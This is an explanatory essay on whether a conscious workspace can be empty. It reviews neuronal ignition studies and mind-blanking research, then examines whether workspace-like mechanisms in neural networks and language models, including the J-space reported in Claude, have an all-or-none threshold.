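Near the threshold, a stimulus has only some chance of entering the workspace. Dehaene and Changeux presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times at an intermediate level of arousal. The upward wave appeared on most trials, but the later activity was either strong and prolonged or nearly absent, with little in between. A stimulus was more likely to ignite the network if it arrived when ongoing oscillations had already brought the neurons close to firing.

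Recordings from inside the human brain show a similar two-stage response. Gaillard and colleagues flashed words for 29 milliseconds to ten epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Some words were visible. A pattern shown immediately afterward masked the others, and the patients could only guess how to classify them. Masked words produced a response at 24% of 176 recording sites, lasting 60 milliseconds on average. Visible words produced one at 69% of sites, lasting 378 milliseconds. The difference was especially large in the frontal lobe, where 6 of 19 sites responded to masked words and 18 to visible ones.

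For roughly the first 200 milliseconds, the two kinds of word activated similar visual areas. This fits an upward wave of activity that ignites only in some cases. But the mask also degrades the visual signal, and patients could do the task only on words they saw, so some of the difference may come from processing before or after conscious access.

### Ignition without a stimulus

The simulated network can also ignite without a stimulus. Activity then starts at the highest level and spreads downwards, the reverse of what happens with a stimulus. Spontaneous ignition is rare at the arousal levels in the table. Above an arousal level of about 1.2, the network ignites repeatedly, and if it has more than two contents, it moves between them in random order.

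Dehaene and Changeux used this to test whether a spontaneous "thought" can keep out a stimulus. They picked a moment when the network had ignited by itself for one content. They reran the simulation from the same starting state, adding a stimulus for the other content at various times. During the spontaneous ignition, the stimulus produced only a brief upward wave. The same stimulus ignited the network when it came before or after the spontaneous ignition, and if it came just before, the spontaneous ignition didn't happen. Dehaene and Changeux compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something in plain view.

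A stimulus can therefore fail to ignite either a busy network or a quiet one. The quiet case is the clearest example of an empty workspace. With the arousal signal at 0.6, the simulated neurons don't fire at all between stimuli, but a long enough stimulus can still ignite the network.

It isn't clear which of these settings best represents a normal waking brain. In a 2026 lecture, *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, Dehaene says that changing patterns constantly move through the workspace, even without any input. That matches the high-arousal setting, in which one ignition follows another. At moderate arousal, the simulated workspace is empty most of the time. We can't infer how often a real brain is between ignitions from a network of fewer than a thousand neurons with two possible contents.

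### Too weak or crowded out

*Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* (Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two ways a stimulus can fail to reach consciousness. A subliminal stimulus is too weak to set off ignition, even if the person is paying attention. A preconscious stimulus is strong enough, but attention is elsewhere, for example because the workspace is occupied.

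Subliminal stimuli still have effects. A masked number that a person never consciously sees can speed up or slow down their response to the next number. Attention can strengthen this effect. In one set of experiments that Dehaene and colleagues describe, the masked number had an effect only when people could direct their attention to the moment it appeared. So a stimulus can receive attention without entering the workspace.

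Preconscious stimuli can produce a large brain response. In the attentional blink, people watch a rapid stream of items and often miss a second target that comes shortly after the first. For about the first 180 milliseconds, the brain responds to a missed word in nearly the same way as to a seen one. Dehaene and colleagues propose that sensory areas can hold such a stimulus for a few hundred milliseconds. It may then enter the workspace once the workspace is free, unless a later item erases it first.

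A preconscious stimulus usually fails to enter the workspace when something else occupies it, so missing such a stimulus is not evidence that the workspace can be empty. Ordinary softmax is roughly similar in that an item with a high score can lose most of its weight to one with a higher score, but it has no counterpart to a subliminal stimulus.

The philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme dispute that preconscious contents are unconscious. They hold that people may experience such contents without being able to report them. For example, when an array of letters flashes up briefly, people say they saw all the letters, although they can name only those in the row that the experimenter then points to. Dehaene and colleagues reply that people overestimate how much they see. Viewers who believe they are taking in a whole scene often fail to notice when a large part of it changes.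 Dehaene and colleagues also doubt that science can currently test for experiences that nobody can report. If Block and Lamme are right, a person with an empty workspace could still be having experiences, but this wouldn't affect whether the workspace can be empty.

### All-or-none responses to a faint sound

If entry to the workspace has a threshold, a stimulus near that threshold should sometimes produce a full response and sometimes none. Average responses can't show this, because an average of 5 could mean that every trial gave about 5, or that half gave 10 and half gave 0. The variation between trials can distinguish these cases. If responses are all-or-none, they vary most when the stimulus is near the threshold, and much less when it is clearly above or below.

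*Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues, 2021) used this to test for a threshold in hearing. Twenty people listened to continuous noise, in which a French vowel sometimes sounded for 200 milliseconds. The vowel was played at five levels, from −13 to −5 decibels relative to the noise, with 160 trials at each level and another 160 with noise alone. In one session, participants identified each vowel and rated how well they had heard it, while an electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded their brain activity through 64 scalp electrodes.

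At −9 and −7 decibels, ratings clustered near zero and above the middle of the scale, with few in between. Every participant's ratings varied most at intermediate sound levels. The EEG response changed gradually with loudness at first, but it was all-or-none from about 250 to 700 milliseconds after the vowel. For most of that period, a statistical comparison gave the all-or-none model a more than 95% probability of best describing the group. When participants didn't hear a vowel, their later brain activity was close to its level for noise alone, however loud the vowel was. Sergent and colleagues could also predict from the EEG alone which vowels people would say they had heard. Given one trial where a person reported hearing the vowel and one where they didn't, their method would tell which was which more than 75% of the time.

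A decision is also all-or-none, so the pattern could have come from preparing an answer. To test this, Sergent and colleagues ran a second session in which the same people heard the vowels but did unrelated tasks. The all-or-none response remained, although the vowels had to be about 2 decibels louder to produce it. However, the P300, a brain wave that many researchers had treated as a sign of conscious access, disappeared. Sergent and colleagues conclude that the P300 reflects the decision about a stimulus, and that access can occur without this wave.

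These results are good evidence of a threshold, but they don't show an empty workspace. In the second session, participants were sometimes asked what was on their minds. They chose the sound 19% of the time, and the EEG predicted these answers better than chance. Most of their other answers were the unrelated tasks or their own thoughts, and they very rarely chose "nothing/I feel sleepy". So when a vowel didn't enter the workspace, something else was usually on the person's mind.

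### Reports of a blank mind

In other studies, people report having nothing on their mind much more often. *Mind-blanking* (Ward and Wegner, 2013) distinguishes this from mind-wandering, in which a person reading a book starts thinking about something else, such as dinner.

In the first of seven experiments, 23 people read *War and Peace* for 45 minutes. Every few minutes, a chime sounded and they answered a yes-or-no question about whether their mind had been in one of three states: blank, wandering or focused. They said yes to 14% of the questions about a blank mind (20 out of 138), 49% of those about wandering and 59% of those about focus.

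The instructions defined the three states so that a person could be in only one at a time. The rates should therefore add up to about 100%, but they add up to 123%. People may have been somewhat too ready to say yes, in which case the true rate of blanking was lower than 14%.

Ward and Wegner also checked how sure people were. In one experiment, 27 readers pressed a button whenever they noticed their attention had left the text, then said whether their mind had been blank or wandering. When asked if they were certain, they confirmed 81% of the blank reports and 97% of the wandering ones. Ward and Wegner suggest that remembering one thought is enough to make people doubt their mind was blank, while a moment of blankness doesn't make them doubt it was wandering.

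Blanking and mind-wandering were also related differently to reading comprehension. Among people who read at their own pace, those who reported more mind-wandering did worse on a comprehension test, but those who reported more blanking didn't. In an experiment with 75 readers, some read text that scrolled automatically, and in that group people who reported more blanking also did worse. A likely explanation is that readers stop moving their eyes when their mind goes blank and later continue where they left off, which they can't do if the text keeps moving. The difference suggests that "blank" isn't just another word for mind-wandering, but it doesn't show that the mind was empty.

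### The brain before a blank report

Munoz-Musat, Le Coz and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking*, recorded the EEG of 62 people during a monotonous task. In some blocks, participants saw a series of digits and pressed a button for each one except 3. In others, they saw faces and pressed for each one except those that smiled. Every 40 to 70 seconds, a question asked what state their mind had been in just before. The researchers then compared the last five seconds before each answer:

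| | On task | Mind-wandering | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers | 52% | 35% | 16% |
| Speed of responses | Intermediate | Fastest | Slowest |
| Missed responses | Fewest | More | Most |
| Late brain wave (P3b) | Clear | Smaller and later | Not visible |
| Telling faces from digits by EEG | Possible from about 200 to 580 ms | Possible at about 200 ms, then intermittently | Not possible |

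The averages add up to slightly more than 100%. The P3b in the table is the part of the P300 that some researchers link to conscious access. Its absence before blank reports is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Sergent and colleagues found that the P300 disappears when people have no decision to make about a stimulus. Participants who had partly stopped doing the task might show no P3b even if they saw the digits.

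In a more informative test, Munoz-Musat and colleagues trained a program to tell from the EEG whether a person was looking at a face or a digit. It succeeded when people were on task and, to a lesser extent, when their minds were wandering. Before blank reports, it never did significantly better than chance, even though the three states had equal numbers of trials.

They also measured how brain areas interact when a person's mind is blank. The rhythms of distant areas were more synchronized than in the other two states, but the areas shared less information, especially the frontal and parietal ones that matter most in workspace theory. This can happen during slow waves like those of sleep, when activity in many areas rises and falls together but the areas exchange little information. Broadcasting a content to the whole brain should increase information sharing, so the drop is some of the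 best evidence that less was being broadcast.

Munoz-Musat and colleagues favour the view that a blank mind has no content and is a real gap in the stream of consciousness. They acknowledge that their data do not settle whether people had thoughts of their own during these moments.

### Other explanations of the blank

People can't report an empty workspace while it is empty, because reporting requires access. They have to rely on memory afterward, and someone who had a dull thought and immediately forgot it might give the same answer as someone who had no thought.

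Ward and Wegner reply that people can often say what they were thinking about even if they hadn't noticed their mind wandering, so they should also be able to tell when they were thinking about nothing. But remembering some unnoticed thoughts doesn't show that people remember all of them, and the ones they forget are those that would lead to a blank report. Ward and Wegner add that people in the first experiment took only about three seconds to answer, but that is about ten times as long as an ignition lasts in the simulation.

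In the EEG study, participants could also answer "don't remember", and the researchers counted these answers as blanks. Such answers made up 2.6% of all answers, or about one in six blanks. But forgetting alone doesn't explain why people were already slower and missed more responses before the question appeared.

A person might also have a thought without noticing it, or notice it but be unable to describe it. Workspace theory holds that people can report what is in the workspace, but they still have to turn their attention to it. Munoz-Musat and colleagues found more fast activity over frontal areas before people reported a blank mind than before they reported mind-wandering. Other researchers have found increased frontal activity when people don't realise their mind is wandering. Some blanks may therefore be mind-wandering that people failed to recognise.

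The distinction between subliminal and preconscious stimuli can help test for a hidden thought. If a thought occupied the workspace, it should block the pictures at a late stage and leave early visual processing mostly intact. Mind-wandering roughly fits this pattern, since the program could still distinguish faces from digits at about 200 milliseconds. Before blank reports it couldn't, which suggests that the pictures had become too weak to enter the workspace. This counts against a hidden thought as the whole explanation. But the earliest brain response to the pictures was similar in all three states, so the visual system was still reacting to them. The program's failure to distinguish faces from digits also doesn't prove that the brain treated them alike.

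Drowsiness probably plays a part. People report more blanks after losing sleep, and earlier research linked blanks to sleep-like slow waves in people who are awake. When Munoz-Musat and colleagues adjusted for how alert people said they felt, most of the differences in background activity and connectivity remained. But a rating on a four-point scale is a crude measure of alertness. People also still responded to more than 80% of the pictures that required a response, so they weren't asleep. (Pressing a button for nearly every picture soon becomes automatic, so they may have been able to do it without conscious access.)

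Drowsiness could well leave the workspace empty. In the simulation, a weaker arousal signal raises the threshold and makes spontaneous ignition less likely. The whole network would then be less excitable, and even a stimulus that would normally enter the workspace might fail to do so. In an alert network, by contrast, the workspace can stay empty because the stimulus is too weak.

The length of the blank is also uncertain. Participants described the moment just before the question, but the researchers analysed the previous five seconds. If an ignition lasts about a quarter of a second, as in the simulation, five seconds is enough time for 20. The averages could come from an empty workspace throughout, or from short gaps between a few unremarkable thoughts. Gaps between ignitions fit workspace theory easily, but the evidence for a workspace that stays empty for several seconds is much weaker.

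Finally, a person may be thinking about the blankness itself. "My mind is empty" is a thought, and if it enters the workspace, the workspace isn't empty. This is especially a concern when people try to clear their minds, since they may be checking whether they have succeeded. In brain scans, deliberate blanking increases activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the frontal lobe, while spontaneous blanking comes with a widespread drop in activity, so the two probably shouldn't count as the same evidence.

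### Awareness without content

Workspace theory can accept an empty workspace as long as the person isn't conscious of anything at that moment. Some meditators, however, describe being fully aware while having no thoughts, perceptions or sense of self. Srinivasan (2020), in *Consciousness Without Content*, explains that such awareness would contradict the theory, because if people are conscious only of what the workspace broadcasts, they can't be conscious when it broadcasts nothing.

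One reply is that the state isn't empty. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger suggests that the brain keeps a model of its own level of arousal, and that in these states this model is all a person experiences. The workspace would still be broadcasting a representation, but the experience seems to have no content because the model isn't about any object, thought or feeling. Similarly, if the workspace broadcast only a representation of itself, that representation would be its content.

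Metzinger also questions the reports, asking how people could later know that they had been in this state, or for how long, if they had no sense of self or time during it. Their traditions may also have taught them what to expect and how to describe it.

Srinivasan is more sympathetic to contentless awareness and argues that it might explain why experience seems continuous. If consciousness comes in separate moments, as some workspace theorists hold, something may need to connect them. Some Buddhist schools describe a basic form of awareness that continues beneath the changing contents or fills the gaps between them. But experience may seem continuous without this background. Ward and Wegner cite William James, who thought consciousness could feel continuous even if it sometimes stopped altogether. A person has no experience during a gap, so they can't notice it at the time.

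Brain recordings haven't settled whether contentless awareness exists. Srinivasan describes an EEG study of experienced meditators in which "thoughtless emptiness" reduced the strength of both fast and slow brain rhythms. In another study, a single Buddhist meditator reported a state without content, and the slow theta rhythm strengthened while the somewhat faster alpha rhythm weakened. Slow rhythms changed in opposite directions in the two studies, and the meditators may not have been in the same state.

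## Artificial workspaces and whether they can stay empty

In the neuronal version of workspace theory, a faint stimulus can fail to enter the workspace even when nothing competes with it. Researchers have built artificial systems with a workspace or a similar bottleneck, and have also looked for workspaces that language models develop through training. The informative test for both is whether a weak candidate with no rival can be kept out, because if it always enters, candidates compete for entry but need no minimum strength.

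### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of several small modules, each with its own state. At each step, new input arrives and only some of the modules update their states. The network has no shared store, so it isn't a full global workspace, but its modules compete to read the input and exchange information only through attention.

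For the competition, the network adds a null input, a row of zeros, to the real input, and each module divides its attention between the two. The zeros produce a key and a value of zero, so this is the same calculation as softmax-plus-one. If the real input is a single item, a module's weight on it depends only on that module's own score.

Up to this point, each module can decline the input by itself. But the network then ranks the modules and runs the *k* modules that give the null input the least weight, where the designer fixes *k* in advance. Here are four modules with *k* set to 2:

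| Module | Score | Weight on input | Runs? | Lower score | Weight on input | Runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.95 | Yes | −5 | 0.0067 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0.73 | Yes | −7 | 0.0009 | Yes |
| C | −2 | 0.12 | No | −10 | 0.00005 | No |
| D | −4 | 0.02 | No | −12 | 0.000006 | No |

With the lower scores, A and B still run, although both give more than 99% of their weight to the null input. They read almost nothing and update their states from what they already hold and from the other modules. So some modules must always run, even when the network takes in almost nothing.

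Later versions keep this rule. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) also activates *k* modules at each step. *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) defines the active modules as those for which the null information is least relevant, so some module is always active, however irrelevant the input is.

A threshold would remove the restriction. If a module ran only when it gave the real input more than half its weight, A and B would run in the first case and none would run in the second. Goyal and colleagues leave varying the number of active modules to future work.

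In one of their experiments, the network receives ten random digits, then a long run of blank inputs that carry no information, and then a signal to reproduce the digits. They trained it with 50 blanks and tested it with 200. The error stayed at 0.00 whether two, three or four of the six modules ran at each step. The error of a standard recurrent network of the same size rose from 0.00 to 3.56, and that of a transformer rose from 0.00 to 0.54.

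The pattern of active modules changed during the blanks. Some modules had to run at each of the 200 steps, so the digits probably survived in the idle ones. If so, the running modules worked somewhat like an attention sink, because they absorbed updates that the network had to make somewhere. One could test this by trying to read the digits from the idle modules alone.

Another experiment suggests that leaving some modules idle helps, although accuracy did not rise steadily with the number left idle. The network read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, including large areas of empty background. After training on images 14 pixels wide, it correctly classified 73% of images 19 pixels wide when four of its six modules ran at each step. Accuracy was 43% with five modules running and 56% with all six.

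### The shared global workspace

*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with a shared store of a few memory slots. The specialists that use the store can be recurrent modules or the token positions of a transformer. At each step, they compete to write to the slots, and then all of them read the result.

The writing step uses ordinary attention. Each slot produces a query, each specialist produces a key and a value, and softmax determines how much each specialist contributes to the slot. In one version all specialists contribute, and in the other only the *k* specialists with the highest scores do, where *k* is again fixed. Neither version has a null input, so specialists with scores of −8, −9 and −10 get exactly the same weights as they would with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

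Softmax favours the most important signals available, even if none of them matters. Goyal and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they write that the competition ensures that only critically important signals reach the workspace.

After the competition, however, a gate controls how far the new mixture replaces what a slot already holds. If the gate closes, the competition has no effect and the slot broadcasts its old content again, so the workspace isn't empty. In Dehaene and Changeux's brain simulation, an ignition dies away within about 300 milliseconds, so a failed competition can leave nothing behind. To empty the gated workspace, the system would have to erase the old content as well as keep out the new.

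A similar problem arises when the specialists read from the workspace. Each specialist applies softmax to the slots and adds the weighted average of their values to its own state. The broadcast leaves that state nearly unchanged only if the average is close to zero, for example because most of the weight falls on a slot with a small value.

The experiments tested whether limited capacity helps, but not whether it helps to write nothing to the workspace. In one task, the model predicted the movements of bouncing balls and was scored on how well it separated them, with 1 being perfect. It scored 0.28 without a workspace, 0.15 with two slots, 0.92 with five, and 0.35 with ten.

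In another task, the model had to find an object at the end of a video in which other objects sometimes covered it. Many moments in the video contain nothing new about the object's position, so the option to write nothing might have been useful. With exactly five specialists writing at each step, the model was right 71.1% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a transformer without a workspace. Goyal and colleagues didn't try a version that allowed steps in which no specialist wrote.

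### The Conscious Turing Machine

Blum and Blum (2020), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*, turned workspace theory into a mathematical model called the Conscious Turing Machine. Its workspace holds exactly one chunk at every tick of a clock. Each chunk includes a short message and a weight. The size of the weight is the sending processor's estimate of the message's importance, and the sign of the weight indicates whether the message is positive or negative.

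Every processor submits a chunk at every tick, but the chunk may be empty. An empty chunk, called a NIL chunk, has no message and a weight of zero. The chunks then compete in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the final winner enters the workspace, which broadcasts it to all processors. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) describes a version with 24 rounds and about 17 million processors.

In the version that Blum and Blum prefer, chance decides each match. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) shows how to make a chunk's overall chance of winning proportional to its strength. If strength is the size of the weight, chunk *i* wins with probability

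$$p_i = \frac{|w_i|}{|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_N|}$$

Suppose four processors submit chunks with weights of 6, 3, 1 and 0. In the first round, the 6 beats the 3 with probability 6/9, and the 1 always beats the 0. Each winner carries forward the combined weight of its pair, so the final is 9 against 1. The first chunk therefore wins the tournament with probability 6/9 × 9/10, or 60%, which is its share of the total weight.

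Like softmax weights, these probabilities add up to one and don't depend on the overall level. If every chunk's weight is a thousand times smaller, the first chunk still wins 60% of the time. A single chunk with a weight of 0.001 among millions of NIL chunks is certain to win.

So the NIL chunk lets a processor abstain, but it doesn't let the competition reject weak content. The null item in softmax-plus-one has a fixed score, and it takes most of the weight when the real items score low enough. A NIL chunk has no strength at all and loses to any chunk that has some. It can win only if every processor submits a weight of exactly zero. (Even then, if some of those chunks contain messages, the result depends on how the machine breaks ties.)

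With so many processors, the workspace would rarely be empty unless something made them all submit zero at the same time. Suppose each of the 17 million has a one-in-a-million chance of submitting a non-zero weight at a given tick, independently of the others. All of them would then submit zero about once in 20 million ticks. The processors learn to adjust their weights, but learning to submit low weights isn't enough to empty the workspace.

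If a NIL chunk did win, the workspace might not count as empty. Blum and Blum define the machine's conscious awareness as all processors receiving the broadcast, and the workspace would still broadcast the NIL chunk, though without a message. By contrast, in the neuronal theory, a stimulus that fails to ignite the network produces no broadcast.

The machine keeps some information that softmax discards. The winning chunk arrives with its original weight and a measure of the combined strength of all the chunks. In the example, these numbers would be 6 and 10, or 0.006 and 0.010 if every chunk were a thousand times weaker. The processors receive both numbers, so they could learn to ignore a weak chunk, but this threshold would apply only after the chunk had entered the workspace.

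The tournament would have a real null option if one processor always submitted an empty message with a fixed weight of, say, 1. A lone chunk with a weight of 0.001 would then win about 0.1% of the time, and one with a weight of 100 about 99%. But as with softmax-plus-one, thousands of weak chunks could together outweigh the empty message.

### The workspace reported in Claude

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers at Anthropic found a workspace-like set of representations that nobody had designed. As Dehaene and Naccache explain, the researchers measured how strongly activity in each layer affects the words the model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. This picks out representations that the model could report if asked. The set, which the researchers call the J-space, accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer.

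Changing the contents of the J-space affects some tasks and not others. While Claude was reading a Spanish text, the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the text was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the text in Spanish. So deliberate answers depend on the J-space, while a routine skill such as continuing a text in the same language can work without it.

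The J-space can hold about 25 active concepts, while most estimates for human working memory are three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache think 25 is too high, because the method counts words and several words may describe one object or scene. A later analysis found one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total, which change abruptly when the topic changes. These figures describe how much the J-space can hold, so they don't show whether the number of ideas ever falls to zero while the model is reading.

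Dehaene and Naccache write of the threshold that "ignition remains to be fully demonstrated". The J-space's abrupt switch to one reading of ambiguous evidence is all-or-none, but one of the competing readings always enters. In another test, Claude's performance fell moderately when it had to keep a concept in mind while doing arithmetic. That suggests a limited capacity, which again concerns competition between contents.

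Their proposed experiment with a single picture at different levels of contrast would test for a threshold. They also suggest a stricter version, in which the stimulus is exactly at the threshold and researchers check whether the response is either full or absent on each run. Sergent and colleagues found this pattern in people who listened for faint vowels. A transformer computes essentially the same internal activity every time it receives the same input, so the runs would have to differ slightly, for example through noise added to the picture.

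People's responses vary partly because the brain is never at rest, and Dehaene and Naccache list the lack of such self-driven activity in artificial systems as a major difference from the brain. A transformer computes only when it has something to process, so between inputs its workspace is trivially empty, with no threshold involved. But a model can supply its own input, since each word it writes becomes part of the text it reads. When the researchers asked Claude to talk to itself, it produced a continuous stream of words, and disrupting the J-space disrupted the stream.

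### The Ignition Index

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) looked for ignition in 12 models of up to 9 billion parameters. Nine are ordinary transformers from the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 families. Two are Mamba models, which have no attention. The last, Huginn, passes its input through the same block of layers many times.

At every layer, Rahbar trained a simple classifier to read a linguistic property from the residual stream or its equivalent, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Accuracy usually rises with depth, and Rahbar fitted an S-shaped curve to the rise:

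$$\text{accuracy}(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $\ell_0$ is the midpoint of the rise, and $\beta$ is its steepness, which Rahbar calls the Ignition Index. The higher the index, the more abruptly the property becomes readable. Rahbar capped the index at 300, and 23% of the fits reached the cap.

| Type of model | Average index | Average without capped fits |
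|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 130.0 | 77.2 |
| Huginn | 111.0 | 56.8 |
| Mamba | 68.7 | 36.4 |

To check the index, Rahbar shuffled the labels so that there was nothing real to learn. The average index fell from 113 to 12, so it responds to real linguistic information. Rahbar attributes the gap between transformers and Mamba to attention, which can send information from any position to later ones, much as a workspace broadcasts its contents.

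The averages make the gap look more reliable than it is. The smallest Pythia model scored 60, below both Mamba models. The two Mamba models average 111 and 79 separately, so a combined average of 69 can't come from the same set of fits.

Many of the values also describe transitions too sharp for the method to measure, because the classifiers run only once per layer. The fitted curve climbs from 10% to 90% of its range over a distance of $4.39/\beta$. If depth is measured in layers, as in the formula, an index of 130 means the climb takes 0.03 of a layer. If depth is a fraction of the whole network, as Rahbar plots it, an index of 176 in the 24-layer Pythia model means the climb takes 0.6 of a layer. Differences between high values may therefore reflect the curve fitting more than the model.

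This study did weaken an input that had no competing input. Rahbar replaced content words with blanks, at probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. But the index measures how abruptly accuracy rises from layer to layer at one signal strength, whereas a threshold for access would appear as an abrupt rise in accuracy at one layer as the signal gets stronger. If inputs became readable suddenly at layer 12 however weak they were, the index would be high even though nothing had been kept out.

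Rahbar predicted that stronger signals would produce steeper transitions, but the results didn't confirm this. Several models had their highest values when the signal was weak. Rahbar suggests that a weak signal either becomes readable in a single layer or not at all. A simpler explanation is that the fits become unreliable when accuracy is close to chance, and most of the capped values occurred at low signal strengths.

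Plotting accuracy against signal strength separately for each layer could test this more directly with the same data. Even then, blanking out words would be a poor way to look for a threshold, because it removes each word's evidence entirely or not at all. If the task is to check whether a subject agrees with its verb and each word is kept with probability 0.6, both remain in only 36% of sentences. The others contain little or no usable evidence, so an abrupt difference between sentences could come from the input. Adding noise to every word's vector would weaken the evidence more evenly. Rahbar describes this method too, but the main results rely on blanking out words.

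### Selective access in vision-language models

Huang and Wang studied nine models that process images and text, from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families. They adapted the method behind the J-space to read concepts from both the part of each model that processes images and the part that produces language. At each layer, the method ranks every word in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the internal state points towards it.

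Their main test of selection used 100 photographs, each with three chosen objects. For each object, they wrote a question that identified it by its colour, position or surroundings without naming it. A model passed the test for a photograph if, at the same layer, the name of the requested object ranked above the other two names for all three questions. A layer whose ranking didn't depend on the question would always fail, because the same object would come first every time.

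In Qwen3-VL-8B, the pass rate was close to zero in the early language layers and rose sharply in the layers that Huang and Wang identify as the workspace. When they repeated the questions with a plain grey image, the pass rate rose much less, so most of the selection depended on the picture rather than on hints in the question. The other models showed broadly similar patterns.

The selected concepts also affect the models' answers. When Huang and Wang showed a model the Canadian flag and replaced its internal representation of Canada with that of Australia, the model named Canberra as the capital. They haven't yet identified how the models broadcast a selected concept to different processes.

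These examples all concern which of several objects ranks first. In another, the picture showed a cup and a book. An instruction to ignore the book made "book" rank much lower, but the model answered "cup" with or without the instruction. The cup was available to rank first in both cases.

Huang and Wang also tested pictures with one main object and no question, which comes closer to a stimulus without a rival. They used 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the object's name became easier to read towards the end of the image-processing layers, harder at the start of the language layers, and easier again in the workspace. All the photographs were ordinary and clear, so the experiment tested only strong stimuli and can't show where a weak one would fail.

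A further experiment compared questions with and without evidence for the answer. For a question about a skateboarding move, the correct word, "grind", ranked first when the model saw the picture. With neither the picture nor a sentence naming the move, "grind" still ranked ninth in the whole vocabulary. The question itself had presumably brought related words to the top, so the model had some content even in this condition.

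A ranking can't show that a workspace is empty, because some word always comes first. The method also rescales each internal state to a standard size before ranking the words, which hides how strong the state was. At the image positions, words such as "photo" and "image" came near the top for almost every picture until Huang and Wang subtracted the average state across many photographs. A high rank can therefore reflect a default that has little to do with the picture.

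Another of their measures could show that nothing is present. It is the share of a state, from 0 to 1, that one can rebuild from the directions that represent a given concept. Unlike ranks, which are relative, it can be close to zero for every concept at once. Huang and Wang used it to follow how a small model learned to connect images with words. Applying it to a single object at decreasing contrast could show whether the object's concept fades gradually from the later layers or disappears below a certain contrast while earlier layers still respond to the object.

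## Whether a workspace analogue needs the option that nothing wins

The table compares neuronal ignition, which can shut out a faint stimulus even without a rival, with five ways in which an attention head can pass on nothing, or almost nothing:

| Mechanism | Can the output be zero? | Does absolute strength matter? | Do candidates compete? | Does the candidates' own strength decide whether nothing gets through? |
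|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a sink | Nearly, if the sink's value is close to zero | Yes, relative to the sink's score | Yes | Yes, but many weak candidates can together outweigh the sink |
| Softmax-plus-one | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Clipped softmax | Exactly | No | Yes | No, it depends on how even the weights are |
| Gated attention | Nearly | No | Yes | No, it depends on the query's token |
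| Sigmoid attention | Nearly | Yes | No | Yes, for each candidate separately |
| Neuronal ignition | Yes, the early activity dies away | Yes | Yes | Yes, together with arousal and attention |

The last row is the only one where candidates compete with each other and must also be strong enough individually to get in. An attention head could work this way too, by discarding every item that scores below a fixed level, splitting a total weight of one among the rest, and outputting zero if none are left. The early version of softpick that Zuhri and colleagues abandoned did almost exactly this with the level at 0, so a lone item got all the weight if it scored 0.1 and none if it scored −0.1. A head can therefore have an all-or-none threshold, but training may leave some heads stuck at zero output.

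### Why a workspace might need a threshold

Suppose a robot has modules for vision, hearing and touch, and its workspace broadcasts whichever signal is strongest. In daylight the signals have strengths of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, so vision wins. In a dark, silent room the strengths are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02, so vision wins again and every module receives noise from the camera. The robot has no way to reject all the signals when even the strongest is weak. This example is a reconstruction, but Dehaene and Naccache think the threshold matters for machines, since they describe ignition as something researchers have yet to fully demonstrate in Claude.

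*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) also treats ignition as one of the theory's core predictions. Its experiment varies the capacity of an artificial agent's workspace and tests for a sudden jump in activation when information gets through. Reducing capacity makes contents compete harder for space, so it doesn't show whether a weak content would stay out of the workspace when there is plenty of room.

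He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, provide some indirect evidence on whether refusing weak contents would be useful. They built a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules that can communicate only through a workspace. One module reads records of who holds each object, and another reads records of where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the first module has to broadcast the holder's name so that the second can look up that person's location. Other questions, such as where Jeff is, need only one module's records, so the broadcast adds nothing.

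On these simpler questions, He and Wu replaced the broadcast with zeros, with an average broadcast, or with one from an unrelated input. Zeros and the average changed the number of correct answers by at most 17, on test sets of 512 questions. The unrelated broadcast cost between 8 and 76 correct answers. A module that needs nothing from the workspace therefore does better with silence than with an irrelevant message. (The irrelevant messages were at full strength, though, so this isn't a direct test of what faint ones would do.)

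The option that nothing wins matters more if a winner holds the workspace for some time. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, a spontaneous ignition kept out a stimulus that would otherwise have entered. If any noise could ignite the network whenever it was quiet, the network would often be busy when something important arrived. A system that chooses again at every step would lose less by always having a winner. Dehaene and Changeux don't make this argument, but it follows from their results.

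In Baars's original theory, a content can also fail because the modules that receive it don't send back positive feedback. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) explains that Baars thought even a strongly activated content needs this feedback to stay in the workspace. This helps explain why people stop noticing things they have got used to, such as the hum of a refrigerator, even when the sound is as loud as ever. If nothing else gained support, the workspace could be empty although a strong candidate was available. None of the attention mechanisms in the table works like this, because a head adds its output before later layers have responded to it.

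### Why a workspace might do without one

He and Wu identify four commitments of workspace theory: specialised processors, competition for limited shared access, global broadcast, and use of the broadcast by the modules that receive it. They don't include a minimum strength for winning the competition, and their experiments suggest that modules can use the broadcast without one.

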